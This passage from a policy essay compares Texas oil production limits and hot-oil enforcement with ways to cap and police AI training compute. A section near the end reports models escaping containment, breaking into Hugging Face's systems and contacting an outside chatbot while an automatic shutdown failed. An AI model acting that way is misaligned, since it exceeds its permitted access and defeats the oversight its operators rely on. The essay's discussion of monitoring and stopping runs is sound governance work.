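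well's share = 1/3 × (1 ÷ number of wells) + 2/3 × (well's acres ÷ field's acres).

In March 1961 the Texas Supreme Court struck down the Commission's use of this formula in the Normanna gas field. The Commission had made an exception to its well-spacing rule to let an operator drill on a 0.3-acre tract next to a 230-acre one. According to the Commission's history, the small tract's permitted output was over 200 times its neighbour's, which makes sense only as a figure per acre.

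For example, in a hypothetical field with ten wells and 2,300 acres, a well on 230 acres would get 10 per cent of the output. A well on 0.3 acres would get 3.34 per cent, almost all of it from the part that the Commission divides equally. The small tract would produce about a third as much gas as a tract 767 times its size, or about 256 times as much per acre. Nearly all of that gas must have come from under other tracts.

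The court held that the order did not let each producer take a proper share of the gas, and that the Commission had no substantial evidence to justify such a large difference. But if the Commission had divided the gas by acreage alone, the small tract's owner could never have paid for a well, because drilling one costs about as much on a third of an acre as on 230 acres.

In September 1961 the Commission issued a second Normanna order, which divided all the gas by acreage but let the owner of a tract of 100 acres or less ask for a special allowable after a hearing. The owner had to prove that the normal allowable would not pay for a well and that there had been no reasonable chance to pool the tract with other land. In 1965 the legislature authorised the Commission to order pooling under certain conditions in newer fields.

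The courts did not remove the old formula everywhere. In 1964 the Texas Supreme Court let it stand in the Appling field, where it had applied for four years without objection and operators had spent large sums drilling small tracts. A compute regulator could also find its first formula hard to change, because developers would sign leases and buy chips based on it, then argue that changing it was unfair.

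### Weak wells and new fields

A weak well that depends on a pump costs money to run every day. If the Commission had cut such a well to 29 per cent of its schedule, the owner might have abandoned it and left the remaining oil in the ground. Texas therefore exempted marginal wells from the monthly percentage.

Two gas fields in Leon County had a more elaborate rule for weak wells, which Justice Hughes (1961) quotes in *Railroad Commission v. Rudman*. Each well had a fixed percentage of its field's output, and a well that could not produce that much was allowed whatever it could produce. If it fell short for six months in a row, the Commission put it in a separate class and divided its shortfall among the stronger wells in proportion to their percentages. The well could return to the normal class only after someone filed a new production test witnessed by a Commission representative.

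Texas also gave newly discovered fields a temporary exemption to encourage exploration. In 1966 the Commission extended it from 18 to 24 months for onshore fields. It also let a field have up to eleven oil wells, rather than six, before the exemption ended.

A compute regulator could copy both exemptions by leaving very small developers outside the cap and exempting new developers for two years or until they had grown by a certain amount.

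### Four developers and 100 units

Texas law entitled each owner to a fair share of the gas in a common reservoir, so a court could judge these formulas by comparing an owner's allowable with the owner's land above the gas. A developer has no comparable claim to any particular amount of training compute, so the regulator would first have to decide what makes a share fair.

Consider a regulator that permits 100 units of compute a month for capabilities R&D. Four developers have enough chips to use 60, 40, 15 and 5 units, or 120 in total. Here is what they would get under four rules:

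| Rule | Able to use 60 | Able to use 40 | Able to use 15 | Able to use 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata: same percentage of capacity for all | 50.0 | 33.3 | 12.5 | 4.2 |
| Pro rata, with the smallest exempt | 49.6 | 33.0 | 12.4 | 5.0 |
| One third equally, two thirds by capacity | 46.2 | 33.8 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| Equal shares | 40.0 | 40.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 |

Under the last two rules, the small developers receive more compute than they can use. The regulator gives the remainder to developers that can use it, as in the Leon County gas fields.

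Exempting the smallest developer reduces the other three's combined allocation by less than one unit. The reduction would be much larger if there were many small developers. Ten of them with 5 units each would take half the cap, and the other three developers could then use only 43 per cent of their capacity. The one with 15 units would get 6.5. It could avoid the cut by splitting into three exempt companies of 5 units each, and the other two developers' combined allocation would fall by the difference.

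### Shares based on past use or present capacity

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, describe how existing emissions markets distribute permits. One method, known as grandfathering, multiplies each company's past emissions by the same factor. Applied to compute, it would be

allowance = scaling factor × past use.

If the four developers used 60, 40, 15 and 5 units last year, the factor is 100 ÷ 120, or 0.83, and the result is the same as under pro rata division. The two rules give different results once the developers' capacities change. If the smallest developer triples its capacity to 15 units, it still receives 4.2 units under grandfathering, but would receive 11.5 under a pro rata division based on present capacity.

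Grandfathering rewards companies that built early, and entrants get nothing unless the regulator reserves some permits for them or lets them buy from others. It can also cause a rush to use compute before the cap begins. If the largest developer knows that this year's use will determine its share, it can run 72 units instead of 60. It would then receive 54.5 units a month instead of 50 for as long as the formula lasts, which reduces its rivals' shares. A regulator could prevent the rush by basing shares on a period that has already ended, if it has reliable records for that period.

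Dividing by present capacity treats entrants better, because they qualify as soon as they have chips. But it also rewards developers for holding idle chips. If the largest developer buys enough chips to raise its capacity from 60 to 80 units, its share rises to 57.1 and the others' shares fall to 28.6, 10.7 and 3.6, even if the new chips stay off. The others can respond by buying idle chips of their own, just as the oil owners drilled second wells. A test of working capacity, like the witnessed test for gas wells, would at least rule out chips that have no power supply.

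A uniform percentage of each developer's own compute, such as Larsen and Dean's 15 per cent, resembles the pro rata rule but does not fix the total. In the four-developer example, the percentage would start at 83.3. If the largest developer then expanded from 60 to 80 units, its allowance would rise from 50 to 66.7, the other three would keep theirs, and the total would rise from 100 to 116.7. Buying chips therefore does not reduce rivals' allowances, which makes the rule easier to agree on, but it does raise the total, which makes the rule a weaker cap.

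The Leon County gas order also set percentages instead of volumes. The Commission worked out each well's allowable only after the month had ended, when it knew how much gas the field had produced. One group of owners, whose fair share of a field was about 5 per cent, took about 50 per cent of the field's gas in August 1959. They argued that the order was void because it did not set their production limits in advance. Hughes rejected the argument, but in July 1961 the Texas Supreme Court reversed that ruling and held that the law required the Commission to fix every allowable in advance.

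A percentage cap on compute would not have quite this problem, since developers know how many chips they have. But the regulator would not know the national total until they had finished buying chips.

A low percentage could also be hard on entrants, even though it applies equally to everyone. An established company under a 15 per cent cap can use the other 85 per cent of its compute to serve customers, but a new developer may have no customers yet. If it owns 5 units of compute, it can use 0.75 for capabilities R&D and must rent out the rest or leave it idle. To use all 5 units for R&D, it would need to own more than 33.

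### Equal shares and split companies

Equal shares favour small developers most. In the four-developer example, the three smaller developers can use all their chips, and the largest bears the whole cut. If a fifth developer arrives with 20 units of capacity, it can use all 20 immediately, which reduces the two largest developers from 40 units to 30 each.

Bornstein and Bedi reject equal shares. They think it would be unfair to give OpenAI, with its hundreds of millions of users, the same allowance as a smaller company such as Harvey AI, because OpenAI would then have to turn users away. Their argument concerns compute for serving customers and is weaker for capabilities R&D, where a cut delays the next model but does not interrupt existing service.

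The more serious problem is that a company can increase its allocation by splitting in two. If the largest developer divides itself into two companies with 30 units of capacity each, there are five claimants instead of four. The halves get 26.7 units each, so their owners have 53.3 instead of 40. The second-largest developer falls from 40 to 26.7. If it splits as well, both groups return to 40 units, but each has the added legal and accounting costs of a second company. A mixture like the one-third/two-thirds formula would reduce the incentive to split but not remove it.

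A regulator could try to stop this by treating companies under common control as one. That works for an obvious subsidiary, but it is harder when one company owns a large minority stake in another and also supplies its chips, as Google and Amazon do with Anthropic. The regulator would have to decide how large a stake one developer must hold in another before the two count as a single developer.

### Selling permits

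An auction needs no formula based on size. Suppose the four developers, from largest to smallest, value each unit at $10 million, $8 million, $12 million and $6 million, and the regulator sells 100 one-unit permits at a single price. The third developer bids the most and gets its 15 units, the largest buys 60, the second buys the remaining 25, and the smallest gets none. The price is $8 million because the second developer would have paid that much for more units.

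If companies can trade permits, the regulator could give them away and still end up with the same division of compute as an auction. Starting from the pro rata division of 50, 33.3, 12.5 and 4.2, the second developer sells 8.3 permits and the smallest sells all 4.2, while the largest buys 10 and the third buys 2.5. The division is again 60, 25, 15 and 0. The largest developer pays $80 million for its extra permits, instead of the $480 million it would have paid for all 60 at auction. The companies keep the $800 million in value that the public would have received from an auction.

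An auction rewards companies that expect to earn a lot from training, or that can borrow as much as those that do. It does not reward a company for having built early, split itself up or bought idle chips. A new entrant can get permits if it has investors. One with a promising idea but little money may end up like the smallest developer in this example, although a free allocation would at least have given it permits to sell.

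The timing of permits matters too. A developer might want three months in a row for one large training run and find two much less useful. If the regulator auctioned each month separately, the developer could win January and February but lose March. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) suggests combinatorial auctions for computing time, in which companies bid on packages. One developer could bid for all three months or none, while another could offer to give up its chips briefly if someone else urgently needed them.

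The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* includes permit auctions. It sets out Plan A, the group's recommendation for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Under this plan, governments confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and cap the production of robots and computing hardware. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) explain in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that governments sell production permits to the highest bidder, and companies can trade them freely. The revenue goes to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend".

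Like the production quotas that Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed, these permits limit the building of chips, not their use for training. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, the cap lets production of robots and compute grow fourfold a year, and by 2032 the United States has a cap of 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s. Companies want even more, so a permit for one robot costs about $200,000, which the reviewer thinks is too low given the plan's other assumptions. The dividend that year is $45,000. It becomes more important later in the scenario, since only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox.

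Growiec and colleagues compare the permits with a tax on chips and robots that pays for a universal basic income. Under the tax, everyone would share the revenue, but a small group would still own the machines. The permits would be harder to avoid than an ordinary tax, because a company has to buy them before it builds anything.

Plan A also exempts small producers. Consumer hardware stays outside the cap at first, because nobody could secretly gather enough home computers to matter. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, governments would reconsider this exemption if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. They might then put consumer chips under the cap or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI.

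An auction within one country would not settle how to divide the total among countries. The reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate and sees no obvious compromise. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a limit based on the number each country already had. Governments would be repeating the companies' dispute over whether to divide by equal shares or by past use.

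### Rewarding efficiency or safety

Many existing carbon markets use benchmarks to decide how many permits a company gets for free. A steelmaker receives permits for each tonne it produces, based on the emissions of an efficient plant. Bornstein and Bedi would do the same for AI:

allowance = output × industry benchmark × company factor.

Output is the number of FLOP the company runs to serve customers, and the benchmark is the power an efficient company needs per FLOP. The company factor is normally 1, but the regulator could raise it to reward clean energy or lower it to punish earlier violations or monopolistic behaviour. Companies could sell spare permits or save them for later years.

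Bornstein and Bedi's formula covers inference but not training. They want to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete, but they think a cap on all AI computing would harm research. They would give permits away because they fear companies would otherwise move abroad.

If the four developers' figures described customer service instead of R&D, a regulator could set the benchmark so that they again received 50, 33.3, 12.5 and 4.2 units. If the third developer needed 20 per cent less power than the benchmark, its 12.5 units would cover 15.6 units of computing. That is slightly more than it can use, and it could sell the surplus.

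Bornstein and Bedi also calculate how much computing a company would choose to do. In their model, a company weighs better performance against cost and uses

compute = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1 ÷ (k + 1)).

Here a is the cost of running one FLOP, b is the price of a permit for it, and k describes how quickly extra compute improves performance. Without permits, b is zero. If k is 1 and a permit costs as much as running the FLOP, the company does 29 per cent less computing. The free allowance does not appear in the formula and affects only whether the company buys or sells permits, as in the four-developer trade.

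That result depends on the allowance staying fixed, but in the proposal it grows with output. A company that needs 20 per cent less power than the benchmark receives permits for 1.25 FLOP for every FLOP it runs and can sell the surplus, so the more it runs, the more permits it has to sell. Total computing could keep rising even as every company became more efficient. The formula rewards efficient companies with many customers. An entrant would qualify for permits as it gained customers, but it could wait a long time for a full allowance if the regulator averaged output over two years, as the European carbon market does.

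An output benchmark would be a poor basis for limiting training. If the regulator counted training FLOP as output, a company would get more permits by training more. If it counted better models as output, it would reward the companies that improved their models fastest, even though a pacing policy is meant to slow that improvement.

Permit rules could instead favor safer developers. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes an aggregate cap on compute for high-stakes training runs, with tradable permits weighted by risk. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and the chance of misuse, and their results would set a multiplier for the permits the developer needs per unit of compute. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the system, and auction revenue could pay for auditors and testing in countries that lack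 them.

A developer with 33.3 permits could use 41.7 units of compute with a multiplier of 0.8, but only 26.7 with a multiplier of 1.25. A good evaluation would therefore let it use 15 more units than a poor one. This gives the developer a strong financial reason to improve its safeguards, but also a reason to influence its evaluators, choose favourable tests or train its models to do well on them.

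Risk weights also make the cap a limit on risk-weighted compute instead of total compute. If all four developers earned a multiplier of 0.8, their 100 permits would cover 125 units of compute. They could use only 120, so the cap would no longer restrain any of them. That makes sense if the evaluations are accurate, since safer training may deserve a higher limit. If they are inaccurate, the regulator has stopped limiting total compute, which it could check, and is relying on risk scores it cannot verify. It could keep total compute at 100 by adjusting the multipliers to average 1, weighted by use, but each developer's allowance would then depend on its rivals' evaluation results.

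Entrants would have to pay for evaluations before they had much revenue, and might start with a high multiplier because they had no track record. But an entrant with unusually good safeguards would do better under this rule than under grandfathering. Christoph admits that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold for a high-stakes run. Regulators might also issue too many permits, as European regulators did at first in the carbon market. Permit prices crashed, and the market became effective only after regulators tightened the cap.

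### Does the number of developers matter?

A rule that helps entrants, or encourages companies to split, would increase the number of developers. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, examines how having more developers would affect the speed and danger of AI development without a limit on research. In the model, each company chooses what share of its compute to use for capabilities research. The companies compete for a commercial prize and are more likely to win it if they finish earlier. A catastrophe at any company destroys every company's future profits.

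| Competing companies | Compute used for capabilities research | Length of development | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A company in the model accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total danger by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, κ is the value of a head start in the contest, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term rises with N because each company considers only its own share of the danger it adds by moving faster. The second term rises with N because each company has more rivals to take the prize from. With Gan's numbers, the required reduction is 5.0 per cent a month for two companies, 8.3 per cent for three and 10.6 per cent for four.

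The middle row of the table is an assumption, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three companies would use half their compute for research. The other rows follow from that choice, and the results are sensitive to it. If a head start were worth half as much, three companies would use only 8 per cent of their compute for research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 per cent.

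Each company added to Gan's model brings its own chips, so the model does not show what happens when more companies divide a fixed total. Under a binding cap, companies could not respond to a new rival by using more compute for research. In the main version of the model, if every company obeys the same limit of 7.7 per cent, development lengthens to 30 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 47 per cent, regardless of the number of companies. A new developer is therefore much less of a worry if its permits come out of the existing total.

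This is a reason to keep exemptions small. Gan also tests what happens when one of three companies almost stops its capabilities research while the other two remain free. Those two slow down only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if all three almost stopped. Exempting one company would probably do less harm than leaving two free, but exempting any developer close to the frontier could still undo much of the benefit. Exempting academic groups and very small companies is safer, because they have too little compute to join the race.

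The division of compute also affects who wins. In Gan's model, a company with half as much research compute as a rival finishes about four months later, and the rival's odds of winning the prize are then about 1.4 times as high. With a year's lead, they would be 2.5 times as high. A permit is therefore valuable to a large developer even if it doesn't need the compute, since holding the permit keeps a competitor from training. In an auction, the developer might outbid entrants for permits and then not use them. The regulator could cancel unused permits, but the developer might then run worthless jobs to keep them. The regulator could also limit how many permits one company may hold, but this would again give large companies a reason to split.

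## How could developers evade the limit at home, and what would stop them?

Texas struggled to enforce its oil limits in the early 1930s, especially in the East Texas field. In August 1931 the governor shut every well there and sent in the National Guard, and the last troops didn't leave until December 1932. In September 1931 the Railroad Commission limited the field to 400,000 barrels a day and each well to 225. According to *The Oil Wars*, an online history of the period, the price of crude rose almost overnight from 2 cents to 85 cents a barrel. That made secretly produced oil far more valuable, and operators exceeded their allowables even with soldiers nearby. The order also ignored differences in acreage and potential output, so owners of the best wells gave up the most.

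Inspections at the wells did not work. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission describes the field inspectors as underqualified and subject to intimidation. Some producers defied the Texas Railroad Commission, while others won federal injunctions against its orders. In March 1933 saboteurs dynamited one pipeline three times.

In autumn 1934, TIME magazine estimated the flow of hot oil at 100,000 barrels a day or more. It gave no source, and smuggled oil is hard to measure. If the estimate was right, hot oil alone came to nearly a quarter of the 425,000 to 450,000 barrels a day that the Commission's engineers thought the field could sustain.

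### From the wells to the pipelines

Hot oil was worth little until it reached a buyer, and its main market was in other states. *Connally Hot Oil Act of 1935* says the federal government banned interstate shipments of it in 1933. In October 1934 a federal board opened in Kilgore, in the middle of the field, and shippers needed its permit to send oil out of Texas. The board took advice from the Railroad Commission's chief enforcement officer, Captain E. N. Stanley, who approved about one application in seven.

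The Supreme Court struck down the ban in January 1935 because Congress had left the president to decide whether to impose it, without setting a policy or standards. A law that let an agency cap compute without guidance from Congress could meet the same objection.

Congress passed the Connally Act 46 days later. The Senate Finance Committee's *Regulation of Shipment of Petroleum in Interstate Commerce and Foreign Commerce* (1937), a hearing transcript, reproduces the text. The Act banned the shipments and allowed the government to seize the oil, inspect company records and require reports on production, refining and transport. Offenders risked a fine of up to $2,000 and six months in prison. The ban also covered anything refined from hot oil, so a producer could not make the oil legal by turning it into gasoline.

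The Act also gave railways and pipelines a reason to check their customers' papers. A carrier that knowingly took oil without a required certificate could face prosecution, and one that refused suspicious oil owed the shipper no damages. A carrier with an apparently valid certificate was safe unless it had reason to doubt the certificate.

Enforcement improved because officials had far fewer places to watch. East Texas had about 22,000 wells, and the federal agency had 60 employees in the field. Even if all 60 had worked in East Texas, each would have had to watch about 370 wells. But the oil had to leave by pipeline, rail or ship, often after passing through a refinery, and one office could check the papers for all of it. According to the National Archives, the board also worked with the state to inspect the wells.

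In the year to June 1936, federal officials received 6,207 permit applications and refused permits for about 1 per cent of the oil. The checks cost a tenth of a cent per barrel, or about $225,000. The government brought 98 criminal cases, and 61 ended in guilty pleas and fines. Harold Ickes, the Interior Secretary, told senators that contraband oil no longer had a market.

Ickes had reason to praise the Act because he wanted Congress to make it permanent, and growing demand for oil had also made the limits easier to bear. But the share of applications that officials approved had risen from one in seven to 96 per cent. The most likely explanation is that most smugglers had stopped applying.

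Some cheating at the wells continued. In the early 1960s, TIME reported that state investigators were finding slanted wells in the same field, which took oil from under other people's land. Shipping permits did little to prevent this, because a slanted well could have its own allowable.

### Where could a regulator watch compute?

A compute regulator would also want to watch a few places that every large training run has to use. There are four obvious candidates:

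| Place to check | Nearest counterpart in oil | What a regulator could learn | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Makers of drilling rigs | How many chips exist and who first bought them | Resales, and how owners use the chips |
| Cloud providers | Pipelines and railways | Who rents which chips, and for how long | Chips that developers own |
| Large data centres | Refineries | Where most of the chips are | Small sites |
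| Power connections | None | Roughly how many chips a site can run | What the chips compute |

Cloud providers are the most like pipelines, so the Connally Act's rule for carriers would suit them well. They would face penalties for knowingly running a large training job without a permit, and would owe the customer nothing if they refused the job. The rule would do little to restrain Google, which trains models in its own data centres.

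Chip makers handle each chip only once, but it may then run for years. Their sales records would show only how much computing was possible, whereas a pipeline's records showed how much oil had moved.

Electricity use is a good way to detect very large sites. A site with 30,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three months, would draw 42 megawatts, roughly as much as 35,000 American homes. A site with 1,000 chips, enough to reach MIRI's limit in a month, would need only 1.4 megawatts, which is normal for a factory. MIRI's limit would therefore be much harder to police than one set at the frontier.

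Sastry and colleagues also discuss building enforcement into the hardware. Manufacturers could limit how chips connect, which would make it harder to assemble a large cluster, or a risky run might need the consent of several parties to start. They warn that any such control gives people a reason to look for ways around it. They would exempt small-scale computing from these controls.

Texas could catch oil produced over the limit after it was pumped, on its way to market. A finished AI model is a file that can leave a data centre over an ordinary network connection, so a regulator has to do most of its checking before or during training.

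### Dividing a run among accounts

A developer might evade a per-run threshold by dividing a large run into smaller ones across several accounts or cloud providers. Bank customers do something similar when they break up a large payment to avoid a reporting rule. Seferis and Fist call the AI version "compute structuring". They are optimistic that it can be detected, but they base this on an analysis of how training works, not on tests with real jobs.

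The argument rests on five assumptions. The first is that fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training. The next three are that these providers record basic facts about each job, know who their customers are, and report large jobs to one another or to a central body. The last is that a developer wants the model within about 18 months, so a countermeasure succeeds if it stretches the work to three years or more.

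Providers already record the chip use they bill for, how much data moves between a customer's machines, and how much enters or leaves the data centre. They would not need to read the customer's code or data. Providers mostly do not report these records yet, and Seferis and Fist expect the obstacles to be political, since several countries would have to cooperate.

The detector would first compare each job with thresholds for total operations, operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines. It would classify a job above all three as training and a job above one or two as possible training. The threshold for total operations has to be well below the legal one, so that the pieces of a divided run still exceed it. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24.

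The detector would then add up each customer's suspicious jobs over time. If their combined total or speed were too high, an inspector would investigate. Suppose the regulator wants a run of 10^26 FLOP to take at least three years. The speed limit would then be about 10^18 operations a second, which is roughly what 2,600 H100s can do in practice. Any customer training faster than that would be inspected, however small each job was.

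Seferis and Fist consider three cases:

- **Jobs in sequence.** Each job continues training the model from the previous one. Dividing the run this way changes neither its total size nor its overall speed, so adding up the jobs reveals it.
- **Jobs in parallel.** Several copies of the model train at once and exchange updates. The data passing between them gives the arrangement away.
- **Disguised jobs.** A developer makes training look like something else, such as a weather simulation. It can add misleading activity, but it cannot remove the computing that the training needs.

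The detector would also flag some real weather simulations. Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because few organisations can afford computing on this scale, so inspectors would have a manageable number of cases. A more serious weakness is that the detector adds up jobs by customer, so it depends on identity checks that can connect accounts held under different names.

Better methods of decentralised training could undo the result for parallel jobs. Researchers have already reduced the communication between sites about 500-fold, but only with models of at most a billion parameters and four servers of eight chips each. Seferis and Fist think that even a 1,000-fold reduction would leave a large and regular flow of data at the frontier. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, and the sites would have to exchange roughly that much at every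 update. The detection method would fail if developers could train the parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end. Seferis and Fist cite experiments from 2023 and 2024, so a regulator would need to check how far the technique has advanced since then.

Regulators would also have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate MIRI cites, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years to cover equally capable models. The detector would still work, but it would have many more jobs to examine.

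Splitting a training run into smaller ones is less effective against an aggregate cap, because the total chip-hours stay the same. A developer would gain only if it could also hide who owned some of the smaller runs.

### False labels and undeclared chips

An easier way for a company to evade a cap on capabilities R&D is to label some of that work safety research or customer service. Cloud bills and electricity readings would not reveal the false label, and the detector would not help much either, because it is designed to detect training, not identify its purpose.

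The Connally Act, which treated gasoline made from hot oil as contraband, suggests a partial remedy. Any job whose output later goes into training a better model could count as capabilities R&D, whatever the company first called it. Auditors would have to trace data from one job to the next, but they would have less need to guess the company's intentions.

Larsen and Dean also want each company to state that it has not mislabelled capabilities work or moved it to outside compute. A company that did either would then be making a false statement, not just stretching a definition. They expect chief executives and boards that could be liable for errors to check the figures more carefully.

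Undeclared chips would not appear in the company's logs. Purchase and electricity records might reveal them, though these would be little help with chips abroad. But a large hidden site would need engineers, technicians and accountants, any of whom might report it.

California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law, mainly those whose job is to manage safety risks. A compute cap would need broader protection, because the person who notices an unregistered rack of chips is more likely to be a data-centre technician than a safety researcher, and may not know whether the chips pose a catastrophic risk.

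### Making evasion unprofitable

When the Kilgore board opened, one notorious shipper had already paid a fine of 7.5 cents a barrel on a large quantity of hot oil. The shipper then persuaded a state court to order a permit for it. Crude sold for $1 a barrel, and oil from a strong new well probably cost no more than 25 cents to produce. With a permit, the shipper could have made 67.5 cents a barrel after the fine. Stanley advised the board to refuse, despite the court order.

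A fixed fine would have the same weakness in AI. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $138 million, so the maximum penalty would add less than 1 per cent to the cost. A better fine would rise with the amount of compute used over the limit. If a permit costs $3 per chip-hour and the regulator catches one violation in four, the fine must exceed $12 per excess chip-hour to make cheating unprofitable.

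The regulator could also reduce the developer's future allowance. Suppose a developer may use 50 units of compute a month and uses 60. Taking away 10 units the next month would leave its total use over the two months unchanged, so the deduction has to be larger, perhaps 20. Even that might not deter a developer that expects to reach an important capability before its rivals, because the penalty would take effect only after it had done so.

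Confiscation worked well for oil because a smuggler could not sell a barrel the government had seized. A trained model can exist in many places at once, so officials who seized a company's servers could not reliably prove that nobody had kept a copy. The staff would also remember what they had learned from the training run.

A regulator could still ban the sale of an illegal model and any models distilled from it, which would remove their market as the shipping ban did for hot oil. But a developer could use the illegal model privately to help build the next one, whereas a smuggler had no use for hot oil he could not sell. The chips are a better target for confiscation than the model because they are expensive, slow to replace and impossible to copy.

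### Stopping a run

Stopping an illegal run before it produced a finished model would be better still. OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that a developer can do this, although its first attempt went badly.

In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company also kept its largest planned run on hold. The company said the tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much compute as the work it monitored.

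On 20 September another model in training got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person responded three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half more hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

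OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It abandoned the run that caused the trouble and planned to restart that model's training.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, lists a central system for tracking and stopping research jobs among the company's revised precautions. OpenAI's *Control Room* says this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself breaks down. It acts on the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't each have to write a stop command into their programs. The delay comes from stored permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表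 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

This deals with the step that failed in September, when people knew about the problem within 18 minutes but took hours to stop the run. The 35-second figure applies to jobs in which a model generates output, including reinforcement learning. OpenAI does not mention the earlier stage of training, in which a model only learns from existing text. OpenAI also controls the switch, so a regulator would need the legal power to order a stop. A run on undeclared chips would probably not be connected to the system.

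A regulator could order a declared run stopped and hear the company's objections afterwards. The Connally Act similarly let courts issue temporary orders against people who seemed about to break the law. A developer can usually resume a run from a saved copy, so a mistaken order would mostly just delay the run. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for a day would waste 2.4 million chip-hours, worth about $5 million at $2 per chip-hour, and the government could compensate the company.

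## What happens when training moves abroad?

A regulator can stop a training run only where its law applies. Texas had a similar problem, because its limits on oil held prices up and made the American market more attractive to foreign producers. *Regulation of Oil Imports* (Kellam, 1961) traces concern about imports to the 1930s. An Oklahoma congressman calculated at the time that foreign oil could reach the east coast for 75 cents a barrel, while oil from the middle of the country cost $1.75. In 1932 Congress taxed imported crude at half a cent a gallon, or 21 cents a barrel, which was about a fifth of the difference.

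Imports also reduced what Texas wells were allowed to produce, because the Commission subtracted them before it set the state's total. Texas could defend the price only by cutting its own output, which left more room for imports. Time reported that the Commission allowed wells only nine producing days one March in the late 1950s, the fewest it had ever set, and that domestic producers blamed imports.

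The federal government tried voluntary limits on oil imports from 1957. According to the U.S. Tariff Commission's *World Oil Developments and U.S. Oil Import Policies* (1973), they failed partly because they covered only crude oil and carried no penalties. A company that limited its imports also had to compete with rivals who were buying cheaper foreign crude.

In March 1959 the limits became compulsory. *Proclamation 3279* (Eisenhower, 1959) held imports east of the Rocky Mountains to about 9 per cent of demand there, on national security grounds. Wells in that region produced substantially less than they could, largely because of state limits. Refineries received import licences based on how much oil they had processed. Gasoline and other finished products had limits too, so companies could not avoid the quota by refining oil abroad.

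Heavy fuel oil had a separate limit, and from April 1959 oil imported overland was exempt. This may help explain why a former oil planner remembered a limit of 20 per cent. Canadian imports kept growing, and Washington did not set a fixed quantity for them until 1970. The big importing companies called the quotas a protectionist victory for independent Texas producers, according to Time's *“National Security” v. Free Trade*. The quotas lasted until April 1973, when domestic wells could no longer meet demand.

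A compute cap would require Washington to control exports, mainly of chips and knowledge, rather than imports. Keeping a foreign AI model out of the American market would not remove the danger, or the military advantage, of somebody having trained it.

A model is also harder to stop than an oil tanker, which needs a port. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. A connection of 10 gigabits a second can send it abroad in about 13 minutes. Often nobody needs to move the file, because customers can use a model, or rent a data centre full of chips, over the internet.

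### American data centres in other countries

An American company could respond to a cap by training in another country. Suppose it has 100,000 chips at home and 100,000 abroad. If a 15 per cent cap on capabilities R&D covered only the chips at home, the company could use 15,000 of those and all 100,000 abroad. The cap should therefore apply to all the chips that the company and its subsidiaries own or rent, in any country. Auditors would still need the host country's permission to inspect a site.

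The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have limited how much computing power could move abroad. It capped most countries at a total of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, apart from special authorisations. Large American cloud companies could get one if they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside a group of close allies. The rule also created worldwide controls on the weights of certain advanced models (Hogan Lovells, 2025).

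These limits were loose for a policy meant to slow AI. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, 50,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days. The government never enforced the rule, announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it, and formally did so in November 2026.

The replacement requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a high risk that the chips will be passed on. American-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, according to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The exemption makes sense for a policy aimed at China, but a compute cap would have to remove it or count the exempt chips. A regulator could at least use the exporters'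 reports to locate many of those chips.

### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese developers can also train on American chips. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips even outside China. But they could still rent someone else's chips, for instance in Southeast Asia.

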